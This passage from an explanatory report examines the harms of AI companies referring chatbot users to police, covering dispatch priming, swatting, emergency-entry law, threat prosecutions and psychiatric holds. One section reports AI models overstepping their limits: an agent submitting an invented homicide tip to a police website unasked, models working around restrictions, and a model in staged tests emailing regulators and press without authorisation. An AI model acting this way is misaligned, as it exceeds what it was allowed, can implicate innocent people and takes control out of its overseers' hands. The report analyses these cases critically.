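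False reports can also harm victims by taking up investigators' time. Grossman and colleagues (2024), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that the US police who handle reports had problems with both their number and their poor quality. A couple of referrals a day will not overload the police, but a law requiring every AI company to report whenever it was unsure might.

### How well experts predict violence

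Human review protects users only if reviewers can tell who is dangerous, which even specialists find difficult. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), by the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues, pooled 73 samples totalling 24,827 people. Professionals had rated these people using structured tools, which combine facts such as age and criminal record, and the study compared the ratings with who later offended. Among people whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated as low risk.

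The tools were thus much better at clearing people than at identifying the dangerous ones. Offending was also common in the groups that the professionals assessed, which is an advantage that no AI company has. Around a quarter of the people in the samples offended again during follow-ups that averaged about four years, a rate more than 200,000 times the base rate in the invented example.

In 2017 Fazel and colleagues published OxMIV, a tool for patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, among whom violence was less common than in the group's earlier work. Developed and tested on Swedish national records, it separated patients who later committed violent crimes from those who did not considerably better than most earlier tools. Yet only about 11% of the patients above the 5% risk cut-off committed a violent crime within a year, because so few patients overall did.

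These percentages understate the tools' accuracy somewhat. Some people rated as high risk may have stayed out of trouble because someone treated or supervised them, and some violence never reaches the records. Predicting whether a former prisoner will be violent in the next four years is also a different task from deciding whether a user means a threat they have just typed. A reviewer at an AI company has no interview, medical file or criminal record, but may have better evidence in the user's own description of the plan. A company could measure how much that helps by testing its reviewers on old cases whose outcomes it knows.

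### When an AI system makes the report itself

The errors described so far begin with something a user wrote, but an AI agent can also send the police a report that has no basis at all. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, around the time in question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

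Nobody had asked Claude to contact the police. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that the model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had forbidden purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and typing in personal data, but it had not told the model to leave forms alone. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page built around a tip form.

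This was not a referral, and because the tip named nobody, no user was wrongly reported. The website's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Police officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is. If the reason was the empty contact fields, a tip from a model that had invented a name and phone number might have reached investigators. A false sighting near a murder scene could seriously harm someone who lived nearby if detectives already suspected them.

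Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police learned of it only on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable. Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) describes the incident as the first known case in which a rogue AI appears to have tried to give the authorities a bogus tip. Reuters also notes that Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to "a person" who knowingly makes one. The law is hard to apply here because Claude is not a person and Anthropic apparently didn't know about the tip for ten weeks.

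In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic groups the tip with other cases from its tests and internal work, and considers all of them to have had minimal real-world impact. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the tip, because nothing was blocking Claude. Anthropic's separate explanation, that Claude was only producing example content, fits better, so training a model to respect restrictions would not be enough to prevent another false tip. Cutting the model off from live websites would prevent one, and Anthropic has done that for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works.

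A model may also deliberately report someone it has concluded is doing wrong. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 document about the model's testing, that the model frequently took drastic action in staged situations that combined serious wrongdoing, access to a command line and instructions such as "take initiative". In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company, where a simulated user asked it a simple question. It came across loosely related evidence that executives planned to hide patient deaths from regulators. Before the user could step in, Claude emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and a news organisation.

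Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 transcripts from automated tests, looking for cases where a model took surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases (14%) for Claude Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. The testers deliberately set up tempting situations, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The classifier also counted drastic acts other than reports to the authorities.

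The tests also do not measure how often such a report would be wrong. The testers wrote the drug company scenario so that the fraud was real. To measure false reports, they would need to write scenarios in which the evidence looks damning but has an innocent explanation, and count how often the model reported those. Anthropic wrote that this kind of intervention was perhaps appropriate in principle but could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

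Anthropic's current guidance for Claude is much more restrictive. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its general-access models to behave, considers a case in which Claude discovers that the business it is working for is running a massive fraud. It says Claude should normally raise its concerns or decline to continue, and should act on its own only if the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are very high. It is stricter about reports to outsiders, and asks Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now.

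Anthropic's reasons mostly concern the risk that Claude is wrong. Claude often lacks the context that would explain suspicious activity, and it can't always check claims or consult a colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. It may also reason its way to a drastic action through a series of plausible steps. Because many copies of the model run at once, the same mistake can recur across many conversations.

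Several of these reasons also apply to Anthropic's staff when they decide whether to refer a user to the police. They too may see only the conversation, and a user can deceive them just as easily. There is good reason to trust staff more than the model, because they have time to reflect and can consult colleagues. But Anthropic asks Claude to have overwhelming evidence before it acts alone, while its consumer terms let the company report users at its sole discretion. Anthropic could reduce this difference by publishing the standard of evidence its staff apply.

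*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on Substack, argues for letting AI systems that work inside companies report misconduct there. According to the essay, current models do this only by accident, because developers have not yet tried to train them to do it well, for example by matching the strength of a report to the strength of the evidence. Such training might help, but to check whether a model's confidence is justified, a developer must compare its reports with what investigators later found. For reports about chatbot users, hardly anyone outside the police has those results.

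## What can happen when officers arrive

In one case, involving the South Korean man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters, the police said publicly what they found after a referral. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that he wrote the messages on 24 November 2026 because Claude's answers had frustrated him. After the referral, the FBI asked South Korea's National Police Agency for help, and Korean police traced his IP address to an apartment in Namyangju, a city near Seoul. Officers came at about 11 a.m. on 2 December to search for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing dangerous. He told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and they ended the investigation at the scene.

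When Moon wrote, the police were still considering whether the man could face charges, since he had made the threat to a chatbot and not in public. A day later the police said they had closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). That makes him the clearest public example so far of a wrongly reported user, as the Brazilian farmer's case is still in dispute.

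Moon writes that Anthropic reported the messages immediately, so most of the eight days before the visit probably passed while the FBI and the Korean police handled the report. A real bomber would have had more than a week to act. The delay did not help the harmless man either, because the officers still arrived prepared for explosives.

### From the tip desk to the front door

Desk staff are probably the first people outside the company to handle a referral. OpenAI has taken at least some cases to the FBI, which runs a national centre for tips from the public. Staff there decide whether a tip describes a threat to life and pass urgent ones to a field office or a local police force. It is not publicly known whether AI companies send their referrals to this centre or to their own contacts.

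Staff who screen tips have good reason to pass on a doubtful one, because it may turn out to be right. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip centre that a young man in Parkland, Florida, had guns and might attack a school. The centre did not forward the warning, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at his former high school.

If the local police treat the tip as urgent, a dispatcher has to send somebody. A research report from the Safety and Justice Challenge explains that on an ordinary emergency call, a call-taker first listens to the caller and asks probing questions. A relative can answer many of these, but an AI company usually can't tell whether the user is at home, drunk or armed except from what the user typed.

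The call-taker also gives the incident a code. MindSite News' *911 Call-Takers Are Demoralized, Overwhelmed* describes an analysis of these codes, done with the Medill School of Journalism. The analysis found that some cities have no code for mental health calls and others have more than ten, and suggests that this can mislead responders. A message from a chatbot company doesn't fit the usual categories well, so someone has to decide whether to code it as a threat, a person with a gun or a person in crisis.

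Gillooly (2019), who studies emergency dispatch, writes that when a call is high-priority, more police cars go out, officers speed to the scene, and they arrive expecting danger. Her example is the 2009 arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates, who was trying to unjam his own front door when a dispatcher sent a sergeant to the address for a possible break-in.

In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) analysed 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults to measure how call-takers influence officers. Some call-takers are more alarmist than others, and calls reach them almost at random, so she could estimate the effect of an alarmist call-taker on otherwise similar incidents. According to the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), which quotes her main result, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call as high priority if the dispatch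 centre had done so. The label affected their judgement even though they could see the situation for themselves. The study measured how officers classified incidents, not whether they used force, so it is only indirect evidence about the danger to the person they visited.

### When officers may enter without a warrant

Police in the United States may walk up to a front door and knock, as any private citizen may. The user can refuse to open it. Officers normally need a warrant to enter a home without consent, but they can enter without one in some emergencies.

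In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the US Supreme Court limited what officers may do on a welfare check. Edward Caniglia had argued with his wife, put a handgun on the dining table and asked her to shoot him. She spent the night at a hotel, could not reach him the next morning, and asked the police to check on him. He spoke to the officers on his porch and denied being suicidal. He agreed to go to hospital for a psychiatric evaluation, but alleged that he did so only after the officers promised not to take his guns. After he left, they went inside and took two handguns.

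A lower court approved this as "community caretaking", a phrase from a 1973 case about the search of an impounded car. The phrase covers police work unrelated to crime, such as helping stranded drivers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, holding that these caretaking duties do not entitle police to enter a home whenever it seems sensible.

The Court still allowed officers to enter in an emergency, and in *Case v. Montana* (2026) it clarified how sure they must be that there is one. William Case told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself, and when she said she would call the police, he said he would shoot them too. She heard a click like the cocking of a gun, then a pop, then nothing. Three officers went to do a welfare check and called in their chief. Nobody answered, and through the windows they saw an empty holster and what looked like a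 suicide note.

About 40 minutes after the first officers arrived, police went in with long guns and a ballistic shield. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet. He was holding a dark object when he threw open the curtain, and an officer who took it for a gun shot him in the abdomen. Officers found a handgun in a laundry basket beside where he had stood. Case recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting a police officer.

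Case argued that the police had needed probable cause to believe he was in danger, the usual standard in criminal investigations. On 14 January 2026 the Court unanimously disagreed. Officers may enter if they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that somebody inside is seriously injured or faces imminent serious injury. The suspicion that justifies stopping someone in the street is not enough. Once inside, officers may search the home only as far as the emergency and their own safety require. They can be wrong about the emergency and still have acted lawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* cites an earlier ruling that they do not need "ironclad proof" of a serious injury.

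This rule fits many referrals badly because it protects people inside the home, and a user who writes about shooting colleagues threatens people elsewhere. To enter the home, police would then need consent, a warrant or another exception. In his separate opinion in *Caniglia*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh lists an exception for threats to the safety of the general public. Police can also ask a judge for a warrant if the chat itself gives them probable cause.

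The rule fits better if the user has threatened a partner who lives there, or has also written about suicide. A company that tells the police that a user seems suicidal may help a dispatcher decide to send a clinician, but it may also give officers a legal reason to enter.

An old chat should be treated as weaker evidence than the phone call about Case. His former girlfriend had heard the pop herself shortly before, and what the officers saw through the windows supported her account. A referral that reaches the police four days after the message, as Anthropic's did in San Francisco, is poor evidence that someone is injured now.

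Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately that the arrival of officers can make a mental health crisis more dangerous. She suggested that officers might first talk to the person by phone or from a distance, ask relatives for help, or bring in trained negotiators. These would also be sensible first steps after most referrals, unless the user is on the way to an attack.

### How often a visit ends in death or injury

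The United States has no national count of welfare checks or mental health calls, so nobody can calculate the risk of dying during one. The Washington Post's database lists 2,053 people with signs of mental illness whom police shot dead from 2015 to 2024, or about 205 a year, according to MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025). This count includes people who were attacking somebody when officers arrived, and excludes people who died in other ways, such as under restraint.

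Another Post count, which Sotomayor cites, covers cases more like the visits discussed here. Over two years, police shot and killed 178 people whom callers had asked them to help. That would be about one death in 11,000 calls if police answered a million such calls a year, or one in 56,000 if they answered five million. Both call totals are hypothetical, and the true total might lie outside that range.

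Sotomayor also cites research that people with serious mental health conditions are seven times as likely as the general population to die in encounters with the police. People who are seriously ill probably meet the police more often, so this figure does not measure the risk in each encounter. Another study she cites, which covered only people shot by police, found that the shooting was 2.1 times as likely to be fatal when the incident involved suicidal behaviour, substance use or serious mental illness as when it did not.

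Injuries are even harder to count. Cincinnati police recorded 37 uses of force on mental health calls from 2015 to 2021, about five a year. Calculating the risk would require the number of calls, and cities differ in what they classify as a mental health call and what they record as force.

Canada's data have a similar gap. The CBC, the public broadcaster, counted 461 deaths in encounters with police from 2000 to 2017, and found that about 70% of those who died had mental health or substance use problems. The RCMP reports using force in about 0.1% of the calls its officers attend. But that figure covers every kind of call, including noise complaints and minor collisions, so the rate on calls about a person in crisis is probably higher.

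All of this evidence comes from comparable visits, not from referrals by AI companies. Officers may see a reported user as both a suspect and someone who needs help, which could make them quicker to use force than on an ordinary welfare check. But they often have time to plan, unlike patrol officers answering an emergency call.

One of the deaths Sotomayor mentions began with a mistaken alert from a private company. Kenneth Chamberlain was a 68-year-old former Marine with a heart condition who lived alone in White Plains, New York. Early on 19 November 2011, his medical alert device went off, apparently by accident. The monitoring company could not reach him, so it asked the police to check on him.

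Chamberlain told the officers through the door that he was fine and had not called them. He told the company the same through the device, and an operator tried to cancel the request. The officers knew he had a history of mental illness and insisted on seeing him. They tried to get in for more than an hour and then forced the door. They used a Taser and a shotgun loaded with beanbag rounds, and then an officer shot and killed him. Police said he had threatened them with a knife, and a grand jury did not indict the officer. Sotomayor notes that the officers could see that he did not need medical attention.

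His family sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court let them pursue their claim over the entry. The court applied the probable cause standard, which the Supreme Court has since rejected. The family might still have succeeded under the newer test, because he said he was well and visibly was, which gave officers little reason to think he needed rescuing.

The company passed on an honest mistake about Chamberlain and tried to correct it within the hour, but by then the officers were making their own decisions. An AI company that reports a user and then discovers it misread a short story could also be too late to call off the police.

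### How the wording of a report affects officers

Information officers hear on the way to a call can change what they think they see when they arrive. Taylor tested this in a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator (*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, 2019). Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, a reprint from an institute where Taylor taught, describes the method. The volunteers came from 18 police agencies in two states and had an average of 11 years on the job.

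Each officer stood in front of a screen with a laser training pistol and heard that a man was walking around a house and peering into the windows. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. About half of the others heard an update that he appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. Then a man matching the description appeared on the screen with his hand in his jacket pocket. For about half of the officers, he pulled out a phone and pointed it at them as if to film them. For the others, he pulled out a handgun.

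Among the officers who saw a phone, 62% of those the dispatcher had told about a gun fired, compared with 28% of the control group and 6% of those told about a phone. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), the university's announcement of the results, attributes the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to stick to a first interpretation and overlook evidence against it. Every officer who saw a handgun fired, whatever the dispatcher had said.

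Each of the three groups had only about 50 officers, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, but the gap between 6% and 62% is too large to dismiss as chance. The experiment shows that one sentence from a dispatcher can make a fatal mistake much more likely. The percentages don't measure how often police shoot people holding phones, because Taylor designed the video so that the phone briefly looked like a weapon, and officers in a simulator know that nobody will die.

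Suppose a novelist uses ChatGPT to help write about a man who plans to shoot people at his former workplace. A reviewer misses the earlier messages about plot and chapters, and the company reports that a user is planning a shooting. The police desk shortens the report, and the officers hear that a man at the address is planning a shooting and may have a gun. When the novelist comes to the door holding a phone, they could mistake it for a gun.

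He is then roughly in the position of the man in Taylor's video. The officers have never read the chat and have no reason to consider that it might be fiction. Likewise, if officers had relied on the chats of the Florida man who pleaded guilty to stalking, they would have expected him to have three guns, though 박 writes that the man's lawyer said he owned none.

In November 2014, a man in Cleveland called 911 about someone pointing a gun at people in a park. He said that the gun was "probably fake" and that the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but the officers never heard either remark. One of them shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. The gun was a replica that fired plastic pellets.

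Gillooly (2020) studied how call-takers turn a caller's description into an official one, and recommended training them to preserve uncertainty. An AI company could also preserve uncertainty in its referrals, for example by saying that it has no evidence that the user owns a weapon, that the user's account contains a long story, or that the reviewers disagreed. These details would add a few lines to a summary such as "planning a shooting", and the police desk would have to pass them on to the officers.

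Such a note could also endanger officers if it were wrong. Police1 reports Taylor's impression that the officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man pulled out a gun. An officer who has heard that a threat is probably fiction might hesitate when facing a real attacker. A company should therefore tell the police what it knows and does not know, without assuring them that the user is harmless. Taylor thinks it unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold information about weapons. He recommends tactics that give officers more time to look before they have to decide.

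### Swatting

Swatting is making a false report of violence so that armed police go to a target's home. The best-known death from swatting happened in Wichita, Kansas, on 28 December 2017, after two Call of Duty players argued over a $1.50 bet. One of them asked Tyler Barriss, a Los Angeles man who had made many hoax calls, to send police to the other's home. The intended target gave out an address where he no longer lived and dared Barriss to act.

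Barriss phoned the Wichita authorities and said he had shot his father and was holding the rest of his family at gunpoint. Officers surrounded the house. Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old father of two who had nothing to do with the game, came to the front door. Officers shouted at him to raise his hands. An officer across the street thought Finch, who was unarmed, was reaching for a gun and killed him with a single shot.

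Barriss pleaded guilty and received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019. Prosecutors did not charge the officer.

Figures on how often swatting happens are poor and somewhat old. In a widely quoted estimate, a former FBI agent said the United States had about 400 cases in 2011 and more than 1,000 in 2019. The FBI created a national database in 2023, but police forces report to it voluntarily, so it can't give a full count. A few callers can also greatly change the total. One Californian teenager admitted making more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024.

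Barriss wanted armed police to go to the house, whereas a company that misreads a user is trying to prevent violence. That difference in intent rightly matters in court, but it may not change how officers act when they arrive, because in both cases they may believe that a harmless person is about to kill.

A mistaken referral is less dangerous than a swatting hoax in some ways. A swatter usually describes a murder or hostage-taking in progress, so officers feel they can't wait. A referral more often concerns something that may happen later, so the police have time to look up the user and talk to people who know them. They can also call the company back, whereas a hoaxer will normally hide, and lie again if questioned. But officers who have learned to doubt anonymous callers may trust a large company whose staff have read the messages, and that trust would make a mistake harder to correct.

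Someone might also try to get a company to report another person by writing threats from that person's account, since the company would see the account holder's name. No such case appears to be public, though the victim might never learn where the report came from. A telephone hoax is simpler and needs no access to anyone's account. Before a company refers anyone to the police, it should check for signs that someone else was using the account, and it should tell the police if it could not establish who was typing.

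### Two cases involving AI

In April 2025, police in Port St. Lucie, Florida, killed a 35-year-old man who had become attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet. The New York Times reported that he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia and had come to believe that OpenAI had killed Juliet. During an argument about the chatbot, he punched his father, who called the police. The son then took a knife from the kitchen and said he would make the officers shoot him. His father called again, told the police that his son was mentally ill, and asked them to bring nonlethal weapons. The son ran at the officers with the knife, and they shot him.

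OpenAI is not known to have referred this man to the police. They came because of his father, and the man was dangerous when they arrived, so he was not a wrongly reported user. His death is relevant because his father had given the police the kind of context that a good referral should contain, and his son still died. In Taylor's experiment, accurate information reduced mistakes about a phone, but this man had a real knife. A civilian crisis team like Denver's might have helped earlier in the day, but not once he had the knife.

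In the other case, the person was harmless. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, with an empty bag of Doritos. The school's cameras used Omnilert software to look for guns, and the software marked the crumpled bag as a possible weapon. Officers arrived in several police cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the bag and showed him the picture that had caused the alert.

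This case involved a camera system rather than a chatbot, and the school, not an AI company, brought in the police, but it still tests human review, the safeguard that AI companies rely on most. The school district's safety team had looked at the picture and correctly cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said that its system had functioned as intended, because its purpose was to get a person to check the image quickly.

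An AI company could prevent this failure by withholding its software's flags from the police until a reviewer has finished. But it can't prevent the same failure after a referral, when a correction has to pass through the FBI, a local force and a dispatcher before it reaches a patrol car.

### Most visits end without force

Supporters of earlier reporting can fairly reply that deaths like those of Chamberlain and Finch are famous because they are rare. A US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found that police used or threatened force against about 2% of the people who had contact with them in 2018. Swatting also lends some support to this reply. Callers have made thousands of hoax reports designed to frighten officers as much as possible, but Finch's is the only widely reported case in which police shot the victim dead.

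Nobody has reported a police shooting after a referral by an AI company, though only a few cases are known. In the Florida Claude case, the woman had allegedly written that she had a new gun, but deputies detained her at home "without incident", Constantin reports. The Korean officers left after finding nothing.

At today's volumes, deaths could remain very rare even if referrals are more dangerous than ordinary police visits. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter is equivalent to at least 800 a year. If one in 10,000 led to a death, there would be a death about every 12 years, or about every 15 months if the rate were one in 1,000. Both rates are invented, and some referrals concern users in countries where police seldom shoot anyone. But expected deaths grow with the number of referrals, so they would increase if companies lowered their threshold for reporting or if the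 law required every AI company to report.

A visit can also do harm even when no use of force is recorded. The student in Baltimore County said he had wondered whether the officers were going to kill him. The Korean man had a tactical unit waiting near his home because he had sworn at a chatbot, and his visit would not appear in a count of injuries.

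## Arrest, detention, work and immigration status

The Korean police closed their case within days. Elsewhere a referral could have consequences that last for years, many of which don't require proof that the user was dangerous. A psychiatric hold doesn't require a crime, an employer can dismiss someone over an arrest, and US immigration authorities have cancelled students' records over little more than a match in a police database.

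The direct evidence from chatbot referrals covers criminal charges and one lost job. The evidence on the other harms comes from people the police arrested or detained for other reasons.

### The Florida arrest

The case against the woman whom Anthropic reported over messages about shooting at a Florida sheriff's office is the best example of a prosecution based on words typed to a chatbot. According to Constantin, the arrest report dates the alleged threat to 26 September 2026, and a message in which she wrote that she had got a new gun to the next day. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reports that she was charged on 30 September with a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. A court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. The press does not seem to have reported what happened there.

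Neither the charge nor the published reports establish that she had a gun or meant to use one. The sheriff said she told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". Wilkins infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. Her diary remark may have hurt her, because she came close to admitting that she wrote the messages, but it also supports her best defence, that she thought she was writing privately.

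### Whether words typed to a machine can be a threat

Section 836.10 of the *2024 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2024) makes it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting. The law applies if the writer does so "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Claude is not a person, but Anthropic's human reviewers viewed the messages. Read literally, the statute probably covers a chat that a company's staff can open.

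The law used to be narrower. In *J.A.W. v. Florida*, a boy had posted threats against a high school on Twitter and said he believed the tweets would be private. An out-of-state watchdog group found them and told the local police, who arrested him at home. A court found against him, but an appeals court overturned the decision. According to FlaglerLive, a local news site, the judges reasoned that the law applied only to threats made directly to the person threatened or to that person's family. Justia's *2019 Florida Statutes* (2019) still included that condition for threats to kill or injure. The legislature removed it in 2021, so a threat can now be a crime even if it never reaches its target.

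Her lawyer can still cite *O'Leary v. State*, a 2013 case about a man who received ten years in prison for threatening a relative on his own Facebook page. The relative did not see the post but heard about it from other family members. The man argued that he had not "sent" it to anybody. The court disagreed, but added that he could have kept his thoughts in a diary or somewhere else only he could read, according to Insurance Journal (2013).

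The woman called Claude a "diary", but other people could access what she wrote, which weakens the comparison. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Written Threats to Do Bodily Harm* (2013), a summary of the case for police officers, explains that a Facebook threat has been sent to anyone who is allowed to view it. Anthropic allows its reviewers to view flagged chats. But the same reasoning would make a threat in an online diary a transmitted threat whenever the storage company's staff had permission to open the file. A judge who found that absurd could require proof that the writer expected a person to read it.

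The US Constitution may require something like that anyway. The First Amendment protects most violent talk but not "true threats", which are serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages. Colorado's courts had asked only how a reasonable person would understand his words. Justice Elena Kagan rejected that test because people would avoid harmless speech if a misunderstanding could put them in jail, SCOTUSblog explains. Prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker is aware that others could regard the statements as threatening violence and "delivers them anyway", according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry on the case.

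Florida's courts have used several standards. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Florida Case Law Update 24-01* (2023) sets them out for police officers. The last column below shows how each one applies to a private chat.

| Mental state | Case | What prosecutors must show | If the user thought nobody would read the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | *T.R.W.* (Florida, 2023) | The user wanted others to see the words as a threat | Not met |
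| Knowledge | *T.R.W.* | The user was practically certain that others would see them as a threat | Not met |
| Recklessness | *Counterman* (US, 2023) | The user knew that others could see them as a threat and went ahead | Probably not met |
| Negligence | *Puy* (Florida, before 2023) | A reasonable person would have seen them as a threat | Possibly met |

*Counterman* requires at least recklessness, which involves actual awareness of a risk, so the case could depend on what the woman knew about Anthropic's monitoring. She had presumably accepted terms that mention it, but she may not have read them.

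A clear warning that staff may read chats and call the police helps prosecutors, because a user who has seen it will find it harder to argue that they expected no one to read their messages. The warning is still worth giving, since it lets people decide what to type.

It is also somewhat unclear whose reaction counts. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Uses Context to Draw Line on True Threats Evidence* describes a federal appeals court's test, which depends on how an ordinary recipient familiar with the context would interpret the words. The intended recipient here was software. If the reviewer counts as the recipient instead, the context is the whole conversation, including any part that makes the message look like a joke or an outburst. A deputy who has only an excerpt doesn't know that context.

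Prosecutors can look beyond the message too. In *B.W.B. v. State*, the case that prompted the police update, a schoolboy sent a friend a photo of himself in a mask with what looked like a gun and the words "Don't go to school tomorrow." The friend took it as a joke. Investigators then found a notebook with a kill list and notes on the Columbine school shooting, and many searches about school shootings. The appeals court upheld the finding against him and did not choose between the standards, because the evidence satisfied all of them. A chatbot user's other conversations could support a case in the same way, or they could equally show that the user was writing a long thriller.

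Birnholtz and Kugler (2026) recall in *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* that many scholars expected *Counterman* to make it harder to convict delusional stalkers, who may not know how their words come across. A user who is not delusional but believes that no human will read the chat has a similar defence.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a message to a chatbot can be a true threat. The woman's case may not settle the question, because most criminal cases end in a plea. Some defendants still appeal after a plea. The man in *O'Leary* pleaded no contest and then appealed, as did Grigoriou, the defendant in another Florida case, about threatening texts. According to the *Grigoriou Appendix* (2026), she accepted a reduced charge of misdemeanour assault but reserved her right to argue that section 836.10 is unconstitutional. The appeals court ruled against her, and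 she asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Grigoriou, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). She had sent her texts to the victim, so even a ruling in her favour might not help someone who wrote only to Claude.

The police need only probable cause to make an arrest, so a harmless user could spend days or months in jail before a judge considers whether the law covers what they wrote. Cheon and colleagues treat the arrest as the point where a chat can enter criminal proceedings. Much of the harm to the user also starts with the arrest.

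### Psychiatric holds

Police may take a confused or distraught person to hospital instead of jail, without a charge or arrest and even if the person has broken no law. None of the referrals that the press has described in detail is known to have ended this way, so the evidence comes from holds that began with relatives, doctors and ordinary police calls.

Under Florida's Baker Act, an officer can take someone for an involuntary examination if there is reason to believe the person is mentally ill and either has refused a voluntary examination or can't judge whether they need one. There must also be a real risk of serious self-neglect, or a substantial likelihood, shown by recent behaviour, that the person will seriously hurt themselves or someone else in the near future. An officer might count a violent chat as recent behaviour. Someone who is only angry should not qualify, but the officer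 has to judge whether a stranger is mentally ill, usually without medical training.

The examination can last up to 72 hours, after which the hospital must release the patient, obtain consent to further treatment or ask a court for more time. *State Laws on Emergency Holds for Mental Health Stabilization* (Hedman et al., 2016) compared the rules across the United States. Most states allowed 72 hours, but the limits ranged from 23 hours to ten days. Only 22 states required any review by a judge, and nine required a judge's approval before the hospital admitted the person. In most states, a wrongly reported user could therefore be admitted and released before any judge reviewed the case.

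The patient may also have to pay for the hospital stay. Stensland and colleagues (2012) estimated that community hospitals spent about $7,000 treating a patient for depression over an average stay of 8.4 days, and that hospitals charged about two and a half times what care cost them. At those rates, a three-day stay would cost the hospital about $2,500, and the hospital would charge about $6,200. Prices have risen since then, and insurers usually negotiate the charge down, but an uninsured patient may receive the full bill for care they refused.

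The best recent causal study suggests that psychiatric holds, which are meant to keep people alive, raise the risk of death for many patients. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), by the economists Natalia Emanuel and Valentin Bolotnyy and the data scientist Pim Welle, uses records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Simply comparing patients who were held with those who were not would be misleading, because hospitals keep the sickest people, who are more likely to die anyway. The study instead compares patients seen by doctors who order many holds with patients seen by doctors who order far fewer. Which doctor is on duty when a patient arrives is close to chance, so the two groups were otherwise alike, and later differences between them reflect the effect of the hold.

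Among patients whom some doctors would have held and others released, a hold more than doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that holds disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may partly explain these increases.

The result comes from one county and does not apply to patients whom every doctor would detain. Someone in a psychotic episode may well be safer in hospital. But a user who has written something alarming and seems calm when officers arrive is the kind of patient doctors disagree about. Still, a harmless user with a secure job and home might suffer less from a short hold than the people in the study, many of whom were already in difficulty.

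An older and larger body of research shows that the weeks after psychiatric discharge are dangerous. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung and colleagues, 2017) pooled 100 studies and found a rate of 1,132 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first three months, about a hundred times the global suicide rate. Many patients were suicidal when they were admitted, so this does not show that hospitals cause the deaths. The Allegheny study provides better evidence on whether they do.

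Holds can also affect gun rights. Federal law bans anyone who has been "committed to a mental institution" from owning guns, but the regulations exclude people admitted only for observation. In *United States v. Rehlander* (2012), a federal appeals court decided that two men hospitalised briefly under Maine's emergency procedure did not count as committed. Some states go further. A Californian admitted to hospital as a danger to themselves or others loses gun rights for five years. In Pennsylvania, an emergency hold of up to 120 hours brings a state ban. A hunter reported for a bad joke can therefore lose gun rights without a trial, though people who believe that most referred users are dangerous will see these bans as a benefit.

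### Looking for work after an arrest

A person can lose a job without being held at all. Most American workers are employed at will, so an employer can usually dismiss someone for missing three days of work or for appearing in the news. The Florida man who admitted stalking his former girlfriend reportedly lost his job before he pleaded guilty. He was not wrongly reported, but a user who was could also lose a job before being cleared.

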